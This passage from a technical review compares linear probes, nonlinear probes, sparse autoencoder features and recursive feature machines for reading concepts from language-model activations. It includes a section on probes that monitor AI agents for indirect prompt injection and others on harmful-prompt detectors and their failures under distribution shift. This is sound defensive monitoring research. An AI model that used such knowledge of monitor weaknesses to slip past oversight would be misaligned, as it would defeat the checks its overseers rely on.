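Linear and nonlinear probes tend to perform similarly on grammar. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compares linear probes with MLPs of different sizes on 247 tasks, such as recognising grammatical categories, and finds similar average accuracy. By default, those probes take a learned mixture of all the layers as input, so the result is evidence about the type of classifier more than about any single layer.

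In 2025, researchers compared a regularised linear regression with an MLP at every layer of 25 language models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe predicted a word's inflection (such as plural, past tense or superlative) and its lemma, or dictionary form. At most layers, their accuracies on English inflection were within about two percentage points of each other. The MLP's advantage was concentrated in the rare categories. In BERT Base, averaged over layers, the linear probe recognised 97.1% of singular nouns and the MLP 97.4%. For superlatives, which had only 52 test examples, the figures were 76% and 94%.

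Lemmas gave much larger gaps, and they went both ways. These are accuracies on nouns, again averaged over layers.

| Model and language | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, English | 0.636 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 0.776 | 0.798 |
| Pythia-6.9B, English | 0.856 | 0.774 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese | 0.887 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, French | 0.840 | 0.856 |

The linear probe beat the MLP on nouns in all six models tested on Chinese and lost to it in all six tested on French. The MLP's losses must come from training, for the reason given above, and some of its wins might too. The linear probe minimised squared error, which penalises even easy examples, so a logistic regression might have closed part of the gap. The lemma task also has thousands of possible answers, many of them rare, which makes it harder for any classifier than a yes-or-no concept with thousands of examples on each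 side.

### Detecting exposure to prompt injection

A monitor for AI agents can check for a yes-or-no concept of that kind: whether the agent has read instructions planted by an outsider. These can arrive in the emails, web pages and other material that the agent reads through tools, which is known as indirect prompt injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained planted instructions, whether or not the agent went on to follow them.

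Each probe takes one vector as input, the activation just after the marker that opens the agent's turn, before the agent generates anything. The vector's entries were standardised, and a separate probe was fitted at each layer of eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The training data covered 8 combinations of attack, system prompt and task environment. The strictest test used 16 other combinations in which the attack, system prompt and environment were all new. For GLM-5.2, one of the larger models, there were about 25,000 training points and 23,000 test points.

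At the best layer, the linear probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Dong and colleagues chose the best layer by its score on that same strict test, so these figures are somewhat inflated. The amount is hard to guess, but it should be small because they found that the signal usually spans several neighbouring layers.

They also tried other probe architectures and report strong held-out performance throughout. The linear probes leave little room for improvement in AUROC in any case, since even a perfect detector could add no more than 0.021 for the easiest model and 0.066 for the hardest. (At a very low false-positive rate, there could still be a useful gap.)

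The Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.909 with 256 training examples. At small training sizes, its AUROC on the training data rose quickly while the strict test score lagged. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe was fitting shortcuts specific to the training settings. An MLP has far more capacity to fit such shortcuts, so someone with a few hundred examples from a few sources has a reason to start with the linear probe.

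### Polynomial classifiers for harmful prompts

Nonlinearity did help modestly in a test with much more training data. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) built detectors for harmful prompts by adding higher-order terms to a linear probe. A second-order term multiplies pairs of activation entries, a third-order term multiplies triples, and so on up to the fifth order. Exclusive or requires such products. In the table of languages, for example, (x₁ − x₂)² is 1 for every mismatch and 0 for every match.

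A separate weight for every product would be hopeless. With 4,096 entries, the second-order term alone would need 4,096², or about 17 million weights, and the fifth-order term about 10¹⁸. They replace these with powers of a limited number of weighted sums:

score = b + w · x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · x)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction and each λₖᵣ is a learned weight. For an activation of 4,096 entries, that makes about 1.05 million parameters, almost the same number as in the MLP with 256 hidden units.

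The polynomial classifier is trained one term at a time. An ordinary linear probe is fitted first and frozen, then the second-order term is fitted to improve on it and frozen, and so on for the higher terms. The classifier can therefore stop after any term, and if it stops after the first, it is exactly the linear probe. For each prompt, it can compute the linear score first and add further terms only while the estimated probability of harm is close to 50%. On Gemma-3-27B, this method often performed about as well as the full polynomial, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

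Their main comparison uses WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training texts and 1,700 test texts and includes many adversarially written prompts. All the detectors used the mean activation over tokens at a single layer, and the MLP had roughly as many parameters as the polynomial. They tried two layers per model and chose the one with the higher validation F1. The scores below are F1 in percent, averaged over five training runs.

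| Model | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test | Polynomial's lead over linear, validation | Polynomial's lead over linear, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 2.08 | 1.24 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 1.85 | 0.04 |

On average, the polynomial beats the linear probe by 0.9 points and the MLP beats it by 0.5. For Qwen3-30B, the polynomial led by nearly two points on validation data, which came from the same source as the training data, but by almost nothing on the test set. Every detector scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation data, a drop many times larger than the gap between any two detectors, so for this task a change of data matters much more than the choice of classifier.

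With 1,700 test prompts, even the larger gaps are not much bigger than chance variation. If two probes disagreed on 5% of the prompts, or 85, chance alone would typically shift the gap in accuracy by about nine prompts, or half a percentage point. Averaging over five training runs doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all five use the same test prompts. The choice of threshold could also account for part of each gap in F1.

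Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains over the linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompt in some models, up to 10% in accuracy. This is plausible, since a linear probe might handle most harmful prompts well and fail on one kind. But 10% is the largest of many noisy differences across categories and models, and the largest tends to overstate the true gain. The researchers did not test small training sets, where they expect both polynomials and MLPs to need stronger regularisation.

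### Control tasks and the dispute over complexity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. A control task keeps the inputs of the real task but replaces the labels with random ones that we would not expect the network to encode.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a simple control task for part-of-speech tagging. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it throughout the corpus, so "walk" might be an adjective wherever it occurs. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have done well on the real task by memorising words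 too.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tagged parts of speech about as accurately as MLPs and were more selective. Bilinear probes, which multiply pairs of entries, were also more selective than MLPs. The MLPs were more accurate on a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend on which. Hewitt and Liang could make those MLPs more selective while losing only a little accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to regularise them, often didn't achieve this.

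Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, base their case for the most accurate probe, however complex, on the mutual information between an activation R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average logarithmic loss on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), because no probe can extract more than the activation contains. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information.

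For a concept present in half the texts, the entropy H(T) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.4 bits and an MLP has a loss of 0.3, the linear probe shows that the activation contains at least 0.6 bits of information about the concept, and the MLP raises that lower bound to 0.7. But the text itself contains at least as much information about the concept as any activation computed from it, so this measure can't show what the network has made easier to read.

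Other papers question whether control tasks measure what they are meant to. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper supported the opposite conclusion. The paper's proposed explanation is that activations may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. If an activation identifies the word, a probe has the information it needs to look up that word's label. In contrast, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends using a control when estimating mutual information, and argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent.

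For detection, control tasks are useful mainly for exposing shortcuts, and researchers have to design each control around a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only usable clue. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they detect more than position.

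In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for four abstract concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used activations from seven open models reading pairs of short texts, which GPT-4o wrote with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. As controls, they also trained probes on random labels and on activations from random tokens. In both cases, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50% at every layer. They conclude that the probes are not learning the concepts by themselves.

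Training a probe on random labels and testing it on the true ones doesn't show how much the probe can memorise. Random labels contain no information about the true ones, so the probe should score about 50% whether it has 40 parameters or a million. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the test labels follow the same random rule as the training labels. A probe that memorises the rule scores well, so this task can show how much a probe is able to memorise.

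Their other control limits the size of the probe. They compressed each activation to 20, 40 or 80 numbers by keeping the directions in which activations vary most, then trained a linear probe on those numbers. The table shows accuracy for ambition, in percent.

| Model and layer | 20 parameters | 40 | 80 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 1 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 15 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |
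| Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 | 63 | 73 | 81 | 84 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 77 | 80 | 83 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 1 | 65 | 67 | 74 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 15 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 89 |

Abdelwahab and colleagues emphasise how well the small probes do, but the last column matters more for a monitor. At layer 15, going from 80 parameters to the full activation removes about 40% to 55% of the errors, a much bigger gain than any nonlinear probe achieved on harmful prompts overall. All the probes in this comparison are linear, so it doesn't directly test MLPs, but it does show that a probe can be made more complex by giving it more inputs as well as a more flexible form. Extra inputs can also hurt. At layer 1 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the probe that used all 896 entries was five points worse than the one that used 80 numbers, even though it could have represented the same boundary.

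## Do sparse autoencoder features improve on a linear probe?

In most tests, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features don't improve on a linear probe. An SAE rewrites each activation as a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hoped that probes built on these features would need fewer labels and work better on bad or unfamiliar data. In the largest comparison, covering 113 datasets, adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods slightly lowered the average score. SAE features are more useful for finding unlabelled concepts and inspecting training data.

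### Learning features without labels

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that learns to copy its input. For an activation x it computes

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

where z holds the features, σ sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is the attempted copy. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

so the network has to copy accurately while using few features. (Some versions have no penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest features.) An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number active at once. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, has widths from about 16,000 to a million for Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries.

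Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea that a network stores more concepts than its activation vector has entries, using directions that overlap slightly. If each text contains only a few concepts, an autoencoder that can use only a few features per text might learn one feature for each concept.

Each SAE feature is a weighted sum of activation entries followed by a threshold. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A probe on several features takes a weighted sum of them, which makes it a two-layer perceptron whose hidden layer was trained without labels. A probe on 16 features has only 17 parameters to fit from labels, compared with 3,585 for a linear probe on the raw activation.

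That is the main reason to expect an advantage with few labels. It should also help when some labels are wrong, since 17 parameters can't memorise many mistakes. If a feature responds to the concept itself, the probe might also keep working on texts that differ in style or topic from its training data. But the features, like a network's later layers, can't add information, so they can only make it easier to learn from limited data.

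### The test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. The test sets averaged 1,945 examples, and each had at least 100. All the main probes used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where the baselines did best.

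To build an SAE probe, they measured how much each feature's average activation differed between positive and negative training texts. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to them, with a penalty that pushes some weights to exactly zero. A preliminary run found that probes improved with more features and a higher L0, while width hardly mattered, so they used the highest L0 available at each of three widths. They based that choice on test scores, a small leak of test data that favours the SAEs.

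They compared these probes with five baselines on the raw activations and tried ten settings for each.

| Baseline | How it classifies | What the ten settings varied |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | weighted sum of all entries | strength of the penalty |
| PCA regression | logistic regression on the directions in which activations vary most | number of directions, up to 100 |
| Nearest neighbours | labels of the closest training activations | number of neighbours, up to 100 |
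| XGBoost | sum of many small decision trees | number and depth of trees, learning rate, sampling, penalties |
| MLP | one to three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units | depth, width, learning rate, penalty |

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other baseline. This supports linear probes over nonlinear ones on a much wider range of tasks than detecting harmful prompts. However, ten settings cover logistic regression's single penalty well, while the researchers tried only ten random combinations of the MLP's settings out of at least 225. With better tuning, the MLP might have done best on more tasks.

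To measure what SAE probes add, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation AUROC. They recorded the chosen method's test AUROC, first with only the five baselines available and then with the SAE probes added. They held out a fifth of the training examples for validation when there were more than 128, and mostly used cross-validation for smaller sets. This procedure, which they call the "quiver of arrows", avoids the inflated results that come from picking the best SAE by its test score.

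Under standard conditions, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding candidates can lower test AUROC because it raises the odds of choosing a method that scored well on validation by chance.

SAE probes had looked most promising under harder conditions, so the researchers varied the data in four ways.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes on average |
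|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | up to 50% of training labels flipped | no gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets, such as English prompts translated into another language | often worse than logistic regression |

When labels are flipped or the texts shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so in these cases they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

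With only a handful of training examples, many methods reached a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probes, so the choice of method was partly arbitrary in the condition where SAEs had the best theoretical case. But SAE probes also trailed logistic regression on average in every condition when the researchers compared test scores directly. The researchers repeated everything except the distribution shift experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same overall pattern, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets.

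In one of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", one feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on prompts translated into French. The feature was most active on the English phrase and didn't respond to the French one at all. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it.

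Earlier, in 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about bioweapons. Their SAE probes took each feature's maximum over all tokens, and their baseline did the same with each raw activation entry. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of baseline works poorly. In their own tests, SAE probes that read only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking maxima over all tokens raised the win rate to 19.6% against last-token baselines, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens, using learned weights. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading more tokens.

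### One feature per concept

A single SAE feature can also serve as the whole detector. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and Gemma's ordinary responses served as negatives. The evaluation set also had harder negatives that used a related word in a different sense, as a text about a river bank would for a concept about lenders. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 for evaluation.

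The table gives the mean AUROC over all concepts for five of the detectors, at two layers of each of two Gemma-2 models.

| Detector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe (logistic loss) | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
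| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

Difference-in-means and the linear probe did not differ significantly. Their average scores were 0.002 apart, but in the larger model each method beat the other by about 0.02 at one of the two layers.

For the last row, Wu and colleagues used the feature whose description had supplied the concept. For the third row, they searched the whole dictionary for the feature with the highest AUROC on the training examples. This raised the mean AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the deficit came from picking the wrong feature. They attribute the last row's low score at least partly to the automatic descriptions, which tend to cover particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise found that SAEs did much better on AxBench's steering task with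 features chosen using labelled data.

The remaining gap of about 0.025 is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a trained detector could score well partly by detecting which model wrote a text. A logistic regression on word counts scored 0.914 without using any activations, and Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical biases in generated text. A linear probe can use its thousands of weights to pick up such clues, whereas a single SAE feature can only be chosen or rejected. The hard negatives reduce this problem but don't remove it.

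Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives per concept, which left about 1% of texts positive. The ranking by F1 barely changed. The SAE features still did poorly, although they might have been expected to do well here because they are usually inactive.

### When the true features are known

No one knows which features a real language model uses, so a poor SAE score could mean that the SAE failed to find the model's features or that the concept wasn't among them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this ambiguity by generating artificial activations from known features. Each of 16,384 features has its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation is a weighted sum of the active ones, about 34 on average, plus a constant vector. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, where one feature can be active only if another is, just as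 a text can mention a golden retriever only if it mentions a dog.

SAEs of five designs, with 4,096 features each, were trained on 200 million activations. Each SAE feature was matched to the true feature with the most similar direction and scored on how well it detected that feature. The best design reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic probes, trained on the same kind of activations with the true labels, averaged 0.974.

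The two F1 scores come from different procedures. The probes covered the 4,096 most common features, while the SAE average covered the true features that SAE features matched. The probes also had about 1.6 million labelled examples, and each had a threshold tuned to maximise F1, whereas an SAE feature counted as active whenever it was above zero. Some of the gap in F1 may therefore come from thresholds, and tuning them for the SAE features would show how much. Raising the SAEs' L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so the point at which a feature switches on matters.

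This benchmark can show that SAEs fail even when every concept is a direction, so nonlinear concepts aren't necessary to explain their poor results. The benchmark's SAEs had a quarter as many features as the data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this encourages an SAE to blend several correlated features into one. They chose this width because they expect SAEs for real models to have too few features as well.

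The benchmark can't show that linear probes are enough for language models, because its features are linear by construction. It also doesn't predict the size of the gap on real activations, which would depend on how many features a real model has and how strongly they overlap and correlate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set those numbers. People's concepts also may not match any single feature of a real model, and the benchmark leaves out this difficulty because its labels are the features themselves.

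### Where the information goes

The threshold in each feature discards information that a linear probe keeps. Suppose a feature for toxicity is active on three of five toxic texts and on none of ten harmless ones. The other two toxic texts tie with the harmless ones at zero, so if ties count as half, the AUROC is (30 + 10)/50 = 0.80. The weighted sum before the threshold might have ranked all 50 pairs of toxic and harmless texts correctly. Adding more features can recover some of the lost information, which fits the finding that SAE probes improve as they become less sparse.

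SAEs can also split a concept across several features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE may represent a curved set of activations with many features that each cover one region. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a related problem in image and text data, where requiring several sparse features to be active together can exclude examples of the concept.

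When an SAE splits a concept across several features, a logistic regression can combine them, so splitting hurts a one-feature detector more than a probe on 128 features. But the probe can only learn to use features that are active in its training data. If an SAE has separate features for "living room" in English and French, a probe trained on English prompts won't learn to give the French one any weight. This may be why the SAE probe failed on the translated prompts.

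Another explanation is that an SAE can do well on its training objective while losing information that a probe could use. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well can therefore get a nearly perfect reconstruction score even if it reconstructs the rest badly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A linear probe on the raw activations can still detect a concept that depends on the unexplained part, but a probe on SAE features may not be able to.

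It is unclear how much this hurts probing, especially for the results above, which came mostly from Gemma-2 models. Gemma-2-9B was the least affected of the ten models, with 70% of its variance in the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study that suggests uneven variance does hurt probing. In it, Saraswatula and Klindt rescaled activations to have equal variance in every direction before training SAEs, and probes on a few features improved even though the reconstructions got worse.

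Newer dictionaries haven't clearly closed the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a different way to learn sparse features, which performs about as well as the strongest SAEs on the same 113 tasks with one or five features per probe.

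### What sparse features are good for

SAE features do better when a detector may use only a few numbers. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the best single SAE feature scored 0.891 on average across four text classification datasets in Gemma 3-4B, and the best single raw entry scored 0.837. On two of the four datasets, the gap was confined to small numbers of features. A full linear probe can use any direction in the activation, so an advantage over individual entries doesn't imply an advantage over it. (A monitoring study from 2025 did find sparse features ahead of raw activations when compute at use was limited.)

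SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. An SAE provides a list of candidate concepts, many with descriptions, that a researcher can search for unexpected patterns. Wu and colleagues suggest the two approaches can complement each other. A researcher could find a concept in an SAE, collect labelled examples of it and train a linear probe to detect it.

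The same kind of search can reveal problems in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that activated on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. It also activated on several sentences labelled grammatical, including "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers then used three language models to label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the original labels. People who had checked the dataset earlier disagreed with only 13%, so some of the models' labels were probably wrong.

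On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 features and then, considerably behind, logistic regression. People had hoped for this resistance to label errors. But the three detectors were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones.

On another dataset, meant for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, an SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Any probe on the last token could use this difference to classify the texts.

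Logistic regression also revealed both problems. The sentences where it disagreed most confidently with CoLA's labels were also mostly ungrammatical, and when run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the ChatGPT probe responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE's practical advantage was that its features already had descriptions and that it split the evidence into several parts a researcher could inspect separately. The descriptions aren't always right, though. One feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

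## Did the best-known nonlinear multi-layer detector beat linear probes given the same layers?

The nonlinear detector beat linear probes only slightly on average, and not on every model. It trains a recursive feature machine (RFM), a kernel classifier that learns which directions in activation space matter, on every layer of a model and combines the results. Over seven detection tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, its best version had a mean F1 of 0.754, compared with 0.750 for a detector with the same structure that used linear regression throughout. The gap was 0.029 on Gemma-2-9B, and there was no gap on the three tasks tested on Llama-3.3-70B.

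A team led by Mikhail Belkin and Adit Radhakrishnan developed the detector. Their article appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026 and covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations, according to *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (Patringenaru, 2026). That account is mostly about steering, changing a model's output by adding a concept's direction to its activations. The detection scores below come from the team's February 2025 preprint.

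### How a recursive feature machine finds a direction

An RFM starts with kernel ridge regression, which scores a new activation x by comparing it with every training activation xᵢ:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

As in a kernel SVM, k measures closeness and each αᵢ is a learned weight. A single formula gives all the weights:

α = (K + μI)⁻¹y

Here K contains the similarity between each pair of training activations, y contains the labels, I is the identity matrix, and μ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

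A plain kernel treats every direction in activation space alike. With 4,096 entries, most directions probably have nothing to do with the concept, and differences along them can make two toxic texts look far apart. An RFM corrects for this by working out which directions the score f depends on. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes as each entry of x increases. Averaging the products of these gradients over the training set gives a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

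M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The RFM then multiplies every activation by the square root of M, which stretches the directions that strongly affect the score and shrinks the rest. It fits a new kernel regression to the rescaled activations, computes a new M, and repeats. The team ran eight rounds at each layer for most tasks.

The top eigenvector of the final M is the direction along which the score changes most, and the team uses it as the concept vector. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they choose the one that makes positive texts score higher.

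This procedure can find a direction that the difference in means misses. Suppose we want to detect strong emotion, and the first activation entry is −2 for furious texts, 0 for neutral ones and +2 for delighted ones. The second entry is irrelevant. A good score would be f(x) = x₁², whose gradient is (2x₁, 0). With one text of each kind, the gradients are (−4, 0), (0, 0) and (4, 0), so the top-left entry of M is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7, and the others are zero. The top eigenvector is (1, 0), which is the right direction. The difference in means is zero along that direction because the furious and delighted texts average to 0, the same value as the neutral text.

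Even with the right direction, the detector still needs a nonlinear step after the projection to detect the concept. Projected onto (1, 0), the three texts score −2, 0 and 2, and no single threshold separates the neutral text, at 0, from the other two.

### From one layer to every layer

The team combines all the layers by stacking. The first stage has one classifier per layer, and the second stage learns how to weigh their outputs together. For an RFM, the first-stage output is the activation's projection onto one or more concept vectors.

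The two stages learn from different texts. The first-stage classifiers would score well on their own training texts at almost every layer, which would tell the second stage little about which layers to trust. The team therefore trains the second stage on scores for validation texts. (The alternative, which *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* uses, is to score each training text with first-stage probes that did not train on it.)

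The study is useful here because either stage can use an RFM or a linear method. Below, "RFM, then linear" means using an RFM to find directions at each layer, then fitting a linear regression on the projections. In that version, the team kept only the top eigenvector from each layer, so the finished detector is linear, like a stack of linear regressions, even though its training is nonlinear. It therefore couldn't detect strong emotion in the example above.

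So if this version beats linear regression at both stages, it must have found better weights, rather than detected concepts that no weighted sum could. Two training methods can give quite different directions from the same texts, as with logistic regression and difference-in-means.

### Seven tasks and two ingredients

Four of the tasks concern hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported. Two come from the HaluEval benchmark, one with answers to factual questions and one with responses to general queries. The third, FAVA, contains passages with several kinds of factual error, such as wrong names and invented facts. In the fourth, HaluEval-Wild, the detector sorts user queries into six types, all of which tend to provoke hallucinations.

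The other three are AgentHarm (requests that would be harmful for an AI agent to carry out), ToxicChat (toxic messages from users) and TruthGen (true and false statements). The team ran all seven tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but only these three on Llama-3.3-70B.

The next table gives the unweighted mean F1 over the tasks. The averages are arithmetic on the team's scores.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, 7 tasks | Gemma-2-9B, 7 tasks | Llama-3.3-70B, 3 tasks |
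|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, best single layer | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.770 |
| RFM, best single layer | 0.734 | 0.713 | 0.815 |
| Linear regression at both stages | 0.750 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| RFM, then linear regression | 0.754 | 0.748 | 0.828 |
| RFM at both stages | 0.746 | 0.732 | 0.827 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, using all the layers adds 0.020 for both linear regression and the RFM. Replacing linear regression with an RFM in the first stage adds 0.004, whether the detector reads one layer or all of them. The extra layers therefore account for five sixths of the 0.024 improvement from the first row to the fourth, and comparing only those two rows could lead someone to credit the RFM instead.

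The RFM did better on Gemma, where it added 0.014 on a single layer and 0.029 in a stack. Here are the F1 scores for each task on that model.

| Detector | HaluEval questions | HaluEval general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One layer** | | | | | | | |
| Linear regression | 0.894 | 0.651 | 0.508 | 0.612 | 0.684 | 0.672 | 0.871 |
| Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.342 | 0.053 | 0.648 | 0.736 | 0.676 | 0.844 |
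| RFM | 0.895 | 0.679 | 0.550 | 0.625 | 0.736 | 0.627 | 0.881 |
| **All layers** | | | | | | | |
| Linear, then linear | 0.896 | 0.695 | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.885 |
| Logistic, then logistic | 0.922 | 0.602 | 0.437 | 0.573 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.858 |
| Linear, then RFM | 0.887 | 0.692 | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.768 | 0.701 | 0.857 |
| RFM, then linear | 0.904 | 0.721 | 0.597 | 0.636 | 0.788 | 0.705 | 0.888 |
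| RFM, then RFM | 0.920 | 0.712 | 0.633 | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.705 | 0.875 |

Two tasks, HaluEval-Wild and AgentHarm, account for about three quarters of the RFM's lead in a stack with a linear second stage. On the other five tasks, the lead averages 0.010.

Unusually, stacking made linear regression worse on HaluEval-Wild, lowering F1 from 0.612 to 0.545. The second stage may have had too many inputs for the 250 validation texts it learned from. The task has six classes and Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so the second stage had 252 inputs if the linear regressions passed on one score per class from each layer. "RFM, then linear" had 42 inputs, one projection per layer. RFM at both stages used six eigenvectors per layer on this task, also giving 252 inputs, and it too scored below its single-layer version. If this explanation is right, a stronger penalty or fewer inputs would help the linear stack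 too. Chance may also have contributed, since each test split had 50 texts and F1 varied by about 0.06 between splits.

On AgentHarm, the team used the benchmark's own validation set for both training and tuning, ran a single split and reported no error estimates. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 352 prompts. RFMs also had their largest single-layer gains on this task, at 0.031 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.052 on Gemma and 0.181 on the 70B model. The 70B gain mostly reflects an unusually poor result for linear regression, as the next table shows.

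| Detector | AgentHarm, 8B | AgentHarm, 70B | ToxicChat, 8B | ToxicChat, 70B | TruthGen, 8B | TruthGen, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One layer** | | | | | | |
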